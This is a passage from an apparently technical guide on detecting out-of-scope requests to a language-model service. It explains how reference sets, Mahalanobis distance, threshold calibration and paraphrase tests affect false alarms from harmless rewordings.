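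The package's default threshold of 0.5 also needs checking. In the documentation's example with GPT-2, an ordinary sentence scores about 0.5 and a line of code about 0.7, so the default could flag many ordinary sentences. The documentation recommends models with at least 7 billion parameters, whose scores separate ordinary sentences from code more clearly.

### Writing the reference set

A reference set defines the task only through its examples. If they are all short, correctly spelled and written by people, the detector treats those traits as part of what is ordinary. The operator should therefore vary everything that doesn't affect whether a request belongs, such as length, politeness, spelling and the use of writing tools, while keeping the intents within the service.

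A two-dimensional example shows how this changes the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose known requests have a mean of zero in both directions, with a variance of 1 along an intent direction and 0.01 along a wording direction. A paraphrase that moves 0.5 along the wording direction has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25. An out-of-scope request that moves 2 along the intent direction has a squared distance of 2²/1 = 4, so the detector ranks the paraphrase as much more novel.

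Now suppose the operator adds as many paraphrases as there are original requests. The mean in the wording direction becomes 0.25, and the variance becomes $0.01 + 0.25^2 = 0.0725$. The paraphrase's squared distance falls to 0.0625/0.0725, or about 0.9, while the out-of-scope request's rises slightly to 4.9. The out-of-scope request now scores higher than the paraphrase, as it should, and the operator needed no examples of out-of-scope requests to achieve this.

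This remedy makes novel requests harder to detect when they stand out mainly through their wording. If people asking medical questions tend to write longer and more anxious messages, a detector that no longer flags such wording loses a useful clue. The rewordings should also cover every intent. If typing errors appear only in complaints about late parcels, a mistyped refund request may still look unusual.

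Adding variety removed most of the Swahili false alarms in Feng and colleagues' safety monitor, but Li and colleagues did not test whether adding paraphrases would do the same for bank requests. The calibration set needs the same variety, in realistic proportions, or the threshold will reflect only the kind of writing it contains.

### Testing with harmless rewordings

Known and novel requests usually differ in several ways, so a test that contains only these two groups can't show which difference a detector responds to. To find out, the operator can take a set of ordinary requests and write two new versions of each, one with the same intent in different words and one with a different intent in wording as close as possible to the original. For "Where is my parcel?", these might be "Any news on my delivery?" and "Where is my passport?"

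The operator then counts how often the version with the new intent gets the higher score. If this happens in about half of the pairs, the detector does not distinguish a change of intent from a change of wording. If it happens in far fewer than half, as the SCOPE results suggest it might for the Mahalanobis distance, the detector mostly measures wording. A person should check that each paraphrase preserves the intent, because a model may drop or add a condition when it rewrites a request.

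The rewordings should come from several people and several language models, and should include some typing errors, as well as speech transcripts if customers use voice. Test rewordings should come from different writers and models than those in the reference set. Otherwise, a detector that has learned to accept only Qwen's style could appear to accept rewordings in general.

The operator should also compare the flag rate on rewordings with the ordinary false alarm rate. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 10 of 200 harmless rewordings should trigger a flag. Chance would rarely produce 20, so a count that high suggests the score is sensitive to wording. The operator can then broaden the reference set or try another score or layer. Li and colleagues found that detectors that averaged the token vectors also responded strongly to paraphrases, so averaging is not a reliable fix.

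All these scores and tests assume that nobody has chosen the inputs to defeat the detector.

The operator should compare the model's answers to the original and reworded requests before trying to remove every flag on a rewording. If the answers are equally good, the flags only inconvenience customers. If the answers to the rewordings are worse, the flags are useful, but the system should respond to them with a clarifying question instead of a refusal.
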